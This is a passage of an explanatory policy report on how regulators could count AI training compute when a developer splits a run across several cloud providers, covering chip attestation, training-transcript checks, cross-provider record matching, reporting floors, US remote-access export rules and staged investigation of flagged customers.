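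1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and issues certificates that show the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the protected environment starts, the hardware measures the software it loads by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip puts this number in a report with the hash and its security settings, then signs the report with its secret key. The random number shows that the report is new.
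4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with that of software it already trusts.
5. If everything matches, the verifier can release the keys to the customer's encrypted data. The Nvidia chip has to pass a similar check before it opens an encrypted connection with the processor.

The verifier learns that a genuine chip started a particular program in a protected state. It doesn't see the training data, the model or the code. Somebody the verifier trusts must have examined the code beforehand, because the hash of an unfamiliar program doesn't reveal what the program does. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on a rival system, says that attestation proves what code was loaded, "not that the code is correct". The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer to have designed the chip honestly and kept its keys safe.

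A standard attestation contains no count of operations. To provide one, the approved software would have to count them and sign the result. Baker and colleagues propose something close to this, in which chips sign "workload certificates" recording the code and data that produced a model. A limited version already exists as open-source software. But a developer could delete an unwelcome certificate, or run the job without creating one. Preventing that would require chips that are permanently unable to start without the approved system software. The software would also have to recognise a model's parameters in memory even if the developer had disguised them, which is still an unsolved problem.

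For a split run, an overseer would want the certificates to form a chain. Each would identify the checkpoint a provider started from, the compute it added and the checkpoint it produced. In a parallel split, the certificates would also have to record updates arriving from other sites. An overseer could then trace the finished model back to its random starting parameters, and a break in the chain would point to missing compute. There seems to be no published test of such a chain on a large run. The nearest practical example in Baker and colleagues is a pilot by the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, which used confidential computing to run safety tests on a model, not to count its training compute.

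### Attestation on AI chips

In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that only Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud fully offered Nvidia's H100 in confidential mode. The H100 did not encrypt its own memory or the fast links between chips. Its successor encrypted both, but no cloud company offered it in confidential mode yet.

Encryption slows training mainly because the chips have to exchange gradients constantly. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, analyse the common arrangement in which chips pass gradients around a ring. With n chips and k exchanges in a training step, the number of encryption and decryption operations per step is

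4 × k × (n − 1).

For GPT-2 XL, an older language model that needed 142 exchanges, this comes to 1,704 operations on four chips. Across six models, encryption made a training step on four chips take 8.68 times as long on average. GPT-2 XL slowed by a factor of 41.6, which fell to about three when the researchers sent gradients in fewer, larger batches. However, they had to imitate the encryption with their own software, because Nvidia hadn't released the necessary drivers.

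The measured slowdown is much smaller on newer hardware. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, tested a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips in 2026. Confidential mode slowed training by 10 to 13 per cent. A training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. With a less precise number format, the slowdown was 24 per cent.

This slowdown doesn't add training operations, but it affects compute estimates based on bills. In the five-provider example, a 13 per cent slowdown would reduce utilisation from 34 per cent to about 30, so a provider that still assumed 34 per cent would overestimate the compute. Confidential mode also turns off Nvidia's detailed profiling tools, which could leak protected data, so the provider may lose some of the measurements it would use to correct the estimate.

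Eight chips is far fewer than the 8,000 at each provider in the example. In confidential mode, chips in different machines cannot exchange data directly over the network. The data has to pass through each machine's main processor, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training. Low-communication methods would reduce the problem between providers, but the thousand or so machines at each provider would probably still exchange data at every step. A new standard called TDISP should allow direct exchange, but the equipment Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

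Many rented chips give the customer no attestation from the manufacturer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a substitute that needs only an ordinary program. The program measures how long different parts of the chip take to reach different areas of memory, which gives each chip a recognisable fingerprint. Together with network measurements, the fingerprint can help check a chip's identity, type and rough location. An overseer might use it to notice that two declarations list the same chips, but it wouldn't show what those chips had computed.

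Attestation can also fail if someone tampers with the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks, disclosed in 2025, that require physical access, and treats machines in guarded data centres as better protected. This is fairly reassuring when a developer rents from an independent provider, because the developer can't normally touch the hardware. Hardware attestation is least dependable at a developer's own sites, where the company with a motive to falsify it also has access to the machines, and where there are no rental bills either.

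Shavit thinks inspectors could find traces of most physical tampering afterwards. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips will withstand determined attackers. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Updates can fix some flaws, but others are permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues are mainly concerned with governments trying to deceive each other. An ordinary company under domestic law would probably be a less capable attacker.

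### Checking the training record

The overseer can also start from the finished model and ask the developer to prove how it was made. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order and the checkpoints saved during training. A genuine transcript gives the overseer the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. The overseer can estimate the training compute as 6ND without knowing which providers supplied the chips.

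In Shavit's design, every chip pauses at random moments and saves a copy of the part of the model it holds in memory. It also records a hash of that copy where the developer can't alter the hash. Later, the developer must produce a training transcript that leads to the saved parameters. A verifier reruns short segments of the training and checks that each ends close to the next checkpoint. The match needn't be exact, because repeating the same training on the same hardware gives slightly different results.

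Each run must begin from random parameters that the verifier can recreate. Otherwise a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one ended. A sequential split across providers would make this misreporting easy, since each provider's stage already looks like a separate job.

The verifier can check the developer's transcript without receiving the developer's secrets. Shavit proposes that the developer first hand over only hashes of the transcript. The full transcript would go to a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier would learn whether the transcript matched the hashes and passed the tests. The method requires pauses during training, storage for checkpoints that may take up terabytes each, and compute to rerun segments. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead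 of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found a cheaper test to use alongside reruns. A language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, they measure

M(d, W) = average error on text kept out of training − error on d.

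M should jump at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on d. If it jumps at another checkpoint, or not at all, the transcript is suspect. When run on 1 per cent of the data, the new tests take about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. For the five-provider run, that would be about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the 6ND estimate for Covenant-72B. Rerunning segments takes additional compute.

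Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters. They detected a transcript that joined two runs, because the model after the join showed no memorization of the text it had supposedly been trained on earlier. A developer could use such a transcript to hide an earlier stage of training at another provider.

Extra data is harder to detect because the verifier can't test the model on text the verifier doesn't have. When the researchers added 50 per cent more text of the same kind, or 5 per cent of a different kind, rerunning the affected segment revealed the addition, because the declared data alone produced noticeably different parameters. A modest addition to a few segments could still go undetected.

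If a developer left one of five equal sites out of a parallel run's transcript, every segment would be missing about a fifth of its training text. Rerunning almost any segment should then expose the omission, if the results for small models also hold for frontier models and low-communication training.

The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces the training data as it trains. A transcript also leaves out discarded synthetic data, although the compute used to generate it counts towards the European total. Choi and colleagues' version of the tests requires full access to the data, code and parameters, and they left a confidential version to later work. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

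Baker and colleagues combine reruns with sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use. The reruns test whether the developer's declaration is accurate, and the sensors test whether it covers all the computing at the site. Reruns alone are not enough because a true transcript for one model doesn't show that the developer trained no others. Shavit makes the same point about companies that publish their transcripts voluntarily. The combined method still needs reliable ways to detect code and data that a developer has designed to pass a rerun, and estimates from sensors would have sizeable margins of error.

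### When one provider is missing

Suppose the developer in the example declares only four of its five providers. All four confirm their shares, and their 32,000 chips produce valid attestations. The chips' meters add up to 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. All of this evidence is true, yet training the model took 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. The completeness problem is that such evidence can show that certain chips did certain work, but not that no other chips contributed.

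Baker and colleagues therefore separate checks on declared work from the search for undeclared work. The search must cover known and hidden data centres, including large collections of chips spread across many sites. They reason that the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest check, since a developer trying to cheat would choose the method least likely to be caught. Better attestation at the four declared providers would not help to find an undeclared fifth provider.

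The amount of hidden compute that matters is the threshold minus the declared total:

10^26 − 8.4 × 10^25 = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is about three-quarters of one provider's share. If the developer had declared only 3 × 10^25, it would have to hide more than three such shares to reach the threshold. An overseer with limited time should therefore look hardest at declarations just below the threshold. Baker and colleagues recognise that small violations can add up, and suggest searching for each kind of violation at, for example, half the overall threshold. That would be too coarse here, because half the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and the omitted share is only 2.1 × 10^25.

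The most direct evidence of the omission is the fifth provider's bill for about 17 million chip-hours. The bill helps only if the provider must check for a declaration and the overseer can connect the account to the developer. The other four providers might also notice regular traffic to an address that matches no declared site, though the developer could have a legitimate reason for it.

The overseer can also check the declaration against the model's size and training data. If the model had 400 billion parameters, the four declared shares would be enough to train it on 35 trillion tokens, and all five would be enough for about 44 trillion. If the developer's internal documents gave the larger figure, the declaration would be incomplete. The overseer could then ask for the training transcript and rerun parts of the training.

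The developer's staff and accounts could also reveal the fifth provider. Somebody had to approve the payments, and engineers had to connect the site to the others. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner than other checks because they need no new technology. The success of these checks would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal they were to the company.

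Random chip inspections don't rely on the declaration. For a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, Shavit calculates that inspecting 60 chips a year from one owner's stock of 100,000 would give a 90 per cent chance of finding a chip used in the run within 30 days of its end. If several owners might have contributed, the inspector has to treat all their chips as one stock, and for ten million chips the number of inspections rises to about 6,000 a year. Strictly, the guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the stated size, because a snapshot from earlier in a run doesn't prove that the run went over the limit. The plan also depends on a registry of chip owners and on chips that save the snapshots.

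If the developer owned the fifth site, there would be no bill to find, and the overseer would have to rely on employees, electricity records and evidence of where the chips went after leaving the factory.

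## Combining records from several providers

If a developer leaves a provider out of its declaration, that provider still has a billing record for the work. The record reveals a split run only when someone combines it with the other providers' records. Whoever combines them will learn how many chips each AI company rents and from whom, which the companies would prefer to keep private.

### Three ways to bring the records together

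The simplest arrangement is for every provider to report its large customers' compute use to a public authority, which adds up the figures. The providers learn nothing about each other. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US Commerce Department, suggests that this kind of one-way reporting could ease concerns about competition law.

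They also want the department to collect a cruder figure every six months, the total compute that US cloud companies have contracted to each region of the world. A sharp rise in small rentals by companies based in China, for example, might mean that developers were structuring their runs or sending small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. Regional totals can't identify a particular run because they combine many customers. But providers probably track these totals already, and an overseer could use them to decide where to look.

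A central register would hold many companies' secrets in one place. The authority doesn't need code or model names. Providers could also report customer numbers instead of legal names, but someone must still be able to match the numbers to companies.

The Cloud Security Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Such reports would help with customers who already look suspicious, but they wouldn't produce a total for a split run, because a provider with a fifth of the work may see nothing suspicious.

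Providers could instead exchange records directly, without waiting for a new authority. Each would learn who its competitors' largest customers are and how much they buy, which companies could use to divide up customers or keep prices high. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict the exchange. They take some hope from the two federal competition agencies, which have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The comparison is limited because compute records describe paying customers whom both companies may want, rather than attackers. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on the question, and possibly a law that protects the exchange.

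Both of their papers also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. A common version works like this:

1. Both providers use the same public rule to turn each customer's identification number into a large scrambled number, h.
2. Provider A raises each h on its list to a secret power, a, and sends the results to provider B. Provider B does the same with its own list and its own secret power, b.
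3. Each provider raises the numbers it received to its own secret power. Provider B returns its results in their original order, so that A knows which customer each belongs to.
4. A customer on both lists now has the same number on both, because (h^a)^b = (h^b)^a. Provider A can recognise the match but can't read B's other entries.

(The providers do this in a form of arithmetic where nobody can practicably work backwards from the result to the secret power.)

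A match shows that two providers have a customer in common, but not how much compute the customer uses. To find the total, each provider can split its own figure into random parts that add up to it, keep one part, and send one to each of the other providers. Each provider then announces the sum of the parts it holds. These sums add up to the customer's total, and no provider sees another's figure. If there are only two providers, each can work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total, so they would need a more elaborate calculation that reveals only whether the total is above the threshold.

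| Arrangement | What other providers learn | What a public authority learns | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to a public authority | Nothing | Every large customer, and how much it rents from each provider | One office holds many companies' secrets |
| Exchange between providers | Their competitors' large customers and how much they rent | Nothing, unless a provider passes it on | Competition law |
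| Matching on encrypted identifiers | Which of their own customers also rent elsewhere, and perhaps the total | Only the cases that providers refer to it | Every provider must use the same identifier for a customer |

Encrypted matching fails if providers write a customer's name differently. "Alder Research Ltd" and "Alder Research Limited" produce completely different scrambled numbers, so the method needs a shared customer identifier, something like the SEC's registration number for large traders. Heim and Egan would also apply the method only to customers near the threshold. In the five-provider example, each provider supplies only about a fifth of 10^26 FLOP, so none of them would enter the customer in the match.

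For providers in one country, reporting to an authority seems better than encrypted matching. It is simpler, and the authority can correct mismatched names and investigate what it finds. Encrypted matching is more attractive where no single authority can legally receive all the records, for example between regulators in two countries.

### How Seferis and Fist would detect a split run

Seferis and Fist give the most detailed procedure for the next step, which is deciding what to add. It rests on five assumptions:

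1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
2. Providers can record the hardware, duration, link speeds and outside traffic of each workload without looking at the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers can report large workloads and their owners to each other or to a central body.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

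Seferis and Fist count the procedure as a success if it makes a secret run take three years or more, even if it can't make one impossible. By then, the rest of the field will have advanced and regulators will have had time to react.

The provider starts by asking the customer what each workload is for. If the customer says training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise it compares three figures with thresholds:

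- C, the compute the rented chips could theoretically perform
- R, that compute divided by the workload's duration
- B, the speed of the links between nodes

If all three figures reach their thresholds, the provider labels the workload "training". If only one or two do, the provider labels it "potentially training". If none do, the provider sets the workload aside.

For a legal threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24, a hundred times lower, because several workloads may turn out to be parts of one run. A thousand H100 chips would reach 10^24 in under twelve days at full rated speed. Plenty of work other than training will deliberately get the middle label, because Seferis and Fist would rather check a harmless workload than miss a dangerous one. They also argue that a customer can disguise training only by adding activity, such as fake internet traffic, and can't reduce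 the compute, rate or link speed that the training needs. The argument is strongest for compute, because the provider can calculate a workload's compute from its own bill, and exceeding C is enough to keep the workload on the list.

The overseer then takes one customer's listed workloads from all providers and looks for combinations:

1. Choose a period of time.
2. Add up the compute of workloads that ran one after another during it, and divide by the time they took together to get a combined rate.
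3. Do the same for workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, D.
4. Do the same for mixtures of the two.
5. Mark the customer for inspection if any sum reaches the legal threshold or any combined rate reaches R. Otherwise, try another period.

Workloads that ran at the same time count together only if they exchanged a lot of data, but workloads that ran in sequence count together automatically, because a sequential split requires only one checkpoint transfer, which is easy to overlook. Counting sequential workloads this way also causes false alarms. For example, a developer that trained one model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP in spring and an unrelated one with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in autumn would be recorded with a combined 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

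Taken literally, the procedure also requires an overseer to check every combination of workloads, and thirty workloads have more than a billion combinations. But the overseer can start by adding up the compute of all the workloads on the customer's list. If the total is below the legal threshold, so is every combination, and the overseer only needs to check the rates.

### The rate test and the five providers

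Seferis and Fist want R low enough that nobody could train a frontier model below it in less than three or four years. Three years is about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, so for a threshold of 10^26

R = 10^26 ÷ (9.5 × 10^7) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

Each provider in the five-provider example supplies

8,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.34 ≈ 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second,

about two and a half times R. Every one of the five could therefore flag the customer alone, on the first day, without knowing that the other four existed. Their totals had given no such warning.

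Smaller shares would still need to be combined. If the same run were split into 20 equal shares, each would run at about 6.7 × 10^17 FLOP per second, which is below R, so only the combined rate of about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second would reveal the run.

The rate test gives early warning but also produces false alarms. A customer who rented one provider's 8,000 chips for one day would fail it, even though a day's work is only 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the threshold. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, that day would cost about $960,000. The rate test is in effect a cluster threshold like the one in Executive Order 14110, set at about 1/100 of the speed.

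Seferis and Fist think the burden of false alarms is tolerable because only a few companies can afford frontier training. Few can afford a whole run, but far more can afford to exceed R for a day, and many of those will be serving finished models to users. A rate above R seems a good reason to ask a customer for a signed declaration, but on its own it is a poor reason to inspect the customer's work.

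### How much the method proves

Seferis and Fist argue from their assumptions and report no tests of the procedure on real or simulated records, so nobody knows how often it would miss a split run or flag an innocent customer. They suggest a value for C but none for B or D, and the results depend heavily on both.

The part that combines workloads starts from a known customer, so accounts under common control have to be identified first. It also starts from a list that includes only running or booked workloads. An overseer would have to keep finished workloads on that list for at least three years. Otherwise, when a training run is split into consecutive stages, each stage would drop out of the total as it ended.

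Measuring data exchange requires records from both the sending and receiving providers. One provider may see that a cluster sent 200 terabytes to an outside address, but the overseer needs a matching record from another provider to know that the data reached a second training site.

Choosing D is harder still. Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of a frontier model by the number of updates in its training, then reduce the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. Take a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, and the 235,000 updates of DeepSeek-V3:

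800 gigabytes × 235,000 ≈ 188,000 terabytes.

Dividing by 1,000 gives a D of 188 terabytes, and dividing by 10,000 gives about 19. The contributors to Covenant-72B reduced their uploads by a factor of about 4,400, so a similar run would fall below the higher figure but exceed the lower one. But a customer who only copied a training text of 44 trillion tokens from one cloud to another would also exceed the lower figure. At four bytes per token, the text takes up about 176 terabytes, roughly nine times that figure.

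The paper appeared in 2026, but the latest works it cites date from 2024. The only low-communication experiments it discusses are the early ones, DiLoCo and OpenDiLoCo, which used models of up to about a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist reasoned that even a thousandfold reduction in communication would leave a large and regular flow of data at frontier scale, and that nobody knew whether such methods would work at that scale. Larger runs in 2026 have weakened both points.

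They concede that the procedure fails if sites can train while exchanging almost no data. Their example is a mixture-of-experts model whose parts, the "experts", train separately until the developer joins them at the end. The problem would be worse if each site could also be small, and they say regulators might then need hardware attestation.

An easier partial remedy is to drop D and add up all of a customer's possible training, whether or not the sites exchanged data. Better communication between sites could not lower this upper limit, but using it would also flag developers that train several separate models at once. The overseer could still use traffic records to decide which flagged developers to look at first.

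With that change, the paper's conclusion that detection is "likely feasible" is reasonable for a customer whom every provider identifies in the same way, because the overseer has to do little more than add up the usage on the customer's bills. If a customer uses several identities, the overseer must first link them, which is harder, and the paper assumes this has already been done.

### Counting every share once

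An overseer who combines records can easily count the same compute twice. Suppose a developer uses four providers, each supplying 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 8.4 × 10^25. One of the four is a reseller that rents its chips from a larger cloud company. If that company also reports the same compute, the total becomes 1.05 × 10^26, and the developer wrongly appears to have crossed a threshold of 10^26.

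A regulator could avoid double counting by splitting the reporting duty. The company that runs the machines would report the chip-hours, and the reseller would report who used them. The regulator would then count the compute once, under the actual user's name.

Repeated reports can also cause errors. If a provider sends a running total each month for a three-month job, its reports will read 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The job took 2.1 × 10^25, but an overseer who mistook the reports for monthly amounts would add them up to get 4.2 × 10^25. Each report therefore has to state the dates it covers and whether it replaces an earlier one.

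Checkpoints can also cause double counting. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP at one provider, then adds 3 × 10^25 at another. The developer's declaration for the second stage correctly lists the 6 × 10^25 FLOP used to produce the starting checkpoint. If the overseer adds that declaration to both providers' reports without noticing the overlap, they will count the first stage twice and get a total of at least 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^25. An identification number for each training run would let the overseer see that the total already included the checkpoint's compute.

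Removing duplicates carelessly is just as bad. The five providers in the main example report the same customer, dates and amount of compute, so a program that deleted every apparent duplicate would reduce the total from 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP to 2.1 × 10^25. The records need to name the building where the work took place, because records of work done in different buildings at the same time must describe different chips.

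### Choosing the reporting floor

Providers can't report every customer, so a regulator has to set a floor below which they needn't report. If there are n providers and each reports any customer that uses at least F, then

largest possible unreported total = just under n × F.

The choices below assume ten providers. The rental costs come from Heim and Egan's 2023 estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million.

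| Floor for one customer at one provider | Most that ten providers could leave unreported | Rental cost of reaching the floor | Time for a provider in the example to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | $35 million | 43 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | $3.5 million | 4 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | $350,000 | 10 hours |

A floor of 10^25 leaves no safety margin for the American thresholds of 10^26, and the first reports would arrive when the run was nearly half finished. A floor of 10^24 limits the unreported compute to a tenth of the threshold. The European threshold of 10^25 would need a floor of 10^23 for the same margin, and many more customers would cross that lower floor.

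It is hard to say how many more customers a lower floor would cover, because Seferis and Fist don't estimate how many their figure of 10^24 would cover. A low floor can be expensive. Banks in the United States and Canada must check every customer, and Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance there cost $56.7 billion in 2022. But even a floor of 10^23 would cover far fewer customers, and a report drawn from billing records is much cheaper than a full identity check.

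The floor should apply to a customer's total at each provider. Seferis and Fist apply theirs to each workload, but a developer may stop and restart a job many times for ordinary technical reasons, and each piece could then fall below the floor. The total should also cover at least three years, the period used for the rate test. If it were reset to zero every January, it would leave out the earlier part of any run that continued past the new year.

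### Resellers and developers' own sites

All of this assumes that the companies with the chips send in records. A reseller may be a small firm with no data centre, and a regulator might not think of it as a provider. Egan and Heim would have the underlying provider find out who is subletting its compute, but that provider depends on what the reseller chooses to tell it.

The Megaspeed case shows how long it can take to reconstruct an intermediary's business afterwards. The Singapore company supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and inspectors later visited the company's sites. US agencies were still investigating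 in November 2026. The investigation concerns where chips went rather than how much training they did, but an overseer tracing a reseller's customers would need similar records.

Egan and Heim allow for a definition of "compute provider" that covers developers' own data centres by including companies that use their own chips, if they have enough of them to pass the threshold. They think this would probably require a new executive order, since the existing authority covers cloud services. The developer would then report its own figure in the same format as the other providers, and it would be added to the total.

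### Foreign providers and remote access

A domestic reporting duty may not apply to a foreign cloud company. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of power in 2023, enough for a big training run. US technology companies owned most of these data centres, but only a minority of the centres held AI chips.

Strict rules in one country could also push customers elsewhere. Heim and Egan worry that developers would choose less regulated providers, and that US cloud companies would move their overseas data centres into foreign subsidiaries. Data-protection laws and the advantage of nearby data centres should slow this at first.

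For export controls, they saw cloud access as easier to govern than chip sales. A government can't recall a chip once it has left the country, but a cloud company can see how much compute a customer uses and end the customer's access at any time. They therefore advised against barring whole countries from the cloud and preferred to restrict particular organisations, with broader restrictions possible if a serious risk appeared.

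US policy has since become stricter. The Commerce Department held in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies in China that couldn't buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent them abroad, and data centres were built in Southeast Asia to serve them.

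On 19 November 2026, the department brought into force an interim rule that narrows the exemption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters and data centres need a licence to supply or use advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence.

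The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For 16-bit numbers, this comes to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The chip count is from The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes it from TechCrunch. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take a little over four years. The limit is therefore close to the R that Seferis and Fist's reasoning produces, although it serves a different purpose. If the customer in the five-provider example had a Chinese parent, each provider's 8,000 chips would be more than ten times the limit.

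The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two competitors' clouds don't obviously fit that description, even if one customer trains a single model on both. The department's decision on this will matter for smaller shares, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on it before the consultation closes in January 2027.

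For anyone counting compute, the rule's most useful effect may be on customer records. It covers access through intermediaries such as resellers. Chip exporters must record whether a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and must resolve any concerns if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the licence also covers access used to train models for the restricted companies. But the rule limits computing power for customers from certain countries. It doesn't require anyone to report a model's training compute, and an American or French developer could split a run across foreign clouds without triggering it.

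The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to grant this power. The department now says its 2023 rules already barred such rentals, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

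The bill would settle the question of authority by letting the department control remote access to chips and other items under US export law. It leaves any limits to later regulations, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but by mid-November the Senate had not, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

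Under national rules, a regulator can't combine records from other countries unless those countries share them. Egan and Heim suggest an international body for compute modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. Members of the Task Force write its 40 recommendations, including those on customer checks, into their own laws. The Task Force also publishes a list of countries with inadequate safeguards and asks members to take extra care with customers from them.

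A body for compute similar to the Financial Action Task Force could agree on a reporting threshold, a record format and an identification number that every provider would accept. But the Task Force sets standards and doesn't add up transactions. Financial investigators share intelligence through a separate organisation, the Egmont Group, which links 166 national units. Adding up a training run's compute across borders would require organisations like both, and the one for sharing records would be harder to create because governments would have to hand over confidential records about their own AI companies.

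Countries with many suitable data centres would matter most. Heim and Egan would start with the United Kingdom, the EU, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea. They prefer persuasion, but note that the United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries or companies that refuse to take part. The threat would be less effective against a country that could make its own chips.

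## Investigating a flagged run without inspecting every workload

After an overseer combines the providers' records, some customers will appear to have crossed a compute threshold without declaring it. Most of them will probably have done nothing wrong, because undeclared runs are rare and screening tests produce false positives.

### Why a flag can't settle a case

Suppose 1,000 customers rent enough hardware to be worth screening, and 10 of them have an undeclared run above the threshold. A test catches 90 per cent of those runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other customers:

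10 × 0.90 = 9 undeclared runs flagged

990 × 0.05 ≈ 50 false alarms

The overseer now has about 59 flagged customers, of whom only about 15 per cent have undeclared runs. One undeclared run was not flagged. If only one of the thousand customers had an undeclared run, the overseer would still get about 50 false alarms and would have to question every flagged customer to find at most one run.

An error rate of 5 per cent is not pessimistic given how workload classifiers have performed in published tests. Seferis and Fist also chose to set their flags to catch too many customers rather than too few.

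A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were entirely independent, it would leave about eight real runs and two or three false alarms. But a chatbot whose power use looks like training may well look like training in its chip counters too. The overseer learns more from a different kind of evidence, such as the customer's own account of the work, which somebody can then check.

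### From a bill to a site visit

A sensible way to investigate training compute is to start with existing records and request more only while the total remains in doubt, though no law prescribes an order of investigation.

| Step | Trigger | Evidence sought | Safeguard for the customer | What closes the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing metadata | The bills add up to more than the customer declared, or come near the threshold with no declaration | Bills, dates, buildings and customer numbers | Nobody collects anything new | The customer can't have reached the threshold, or the excess was a duplicate |
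| Questions to the customer | The bills leave room for an undeclared run | An explanation, parameter and token counts, invoices | Narrow questions and time to answer | An explanation that fits the bills, or a corrected declaration |
| Preserved records from named providers | The customer doesn't answer, or the answer conflicts with the bills | Chip measurements and traffic totals for named accounts and dates | No code or training data, and no search of other accounts | Records that fit the explanation |
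| Independent audit | The records suggest an undeclared share, or fit more than one explanation | Training transcript, checkpoints and internal accounts | The auditor keeps the secrets and reports only the total and its margin of error | A total clearly above or below the threshold |
| On-site inspection | The customer refuses an audit, someone may have altered evidence, or no outside provider holds records | Chips, electricity meters, network connections and staff interviews | Named premises, and a court's permission where the law requires it | An inventory that confirms or corrects the total |

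In the example of the developer that declared four of its five providers, the declared total was 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 1.6 × 10^25 short of the 10^26 threshold. The fifth provider reports an account that appears to be under the same control, with 8,000 chips for 90 days. That account could have supplied about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to put the run over the threshold, so the overseer has a reason to ask about it. With only 2,000 chips, the account could have added at most about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, even at full speed. If the four declared figures were reliable, the overseer could then have closed the case without contacting anyone.

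Suppose the developer replies that the fifth account ran a finished model with 400 billion parameters for its users. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the account's compute would have been enough for

(2.1 × 10^25) ÷ (2 × 4 × 10^11) ≈ 2.6 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 26 trillion. The developer's usage logs should show a number of roughly that size. A somewhat lower number wouldn't prove that the developer had lied, because the 2.1 × 10^25 assumes that the chips were as busy as in training. But a log of only 10 billion tokens would leave nearly all the compute unexplained. The overseer needs a count of the tokens and doesn't have to read anybody's conversations. It should also ask who received the output, since text written to train another model counts towards the European total.

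Providers may not keep detailed measurements for long, so when the overseer first questions the developer, it should also tell the fifth provider to preserve its records. It should collect them only if the developer's answer is unsatisfactory. Traffic that goes to thousands of users and rises and falls each day would support the chatbot explanation. Regular exchanges with the four declared sites for 90 days would be strong evidence against it. Little traffic would not settle the question, because low-communication training also sends little.

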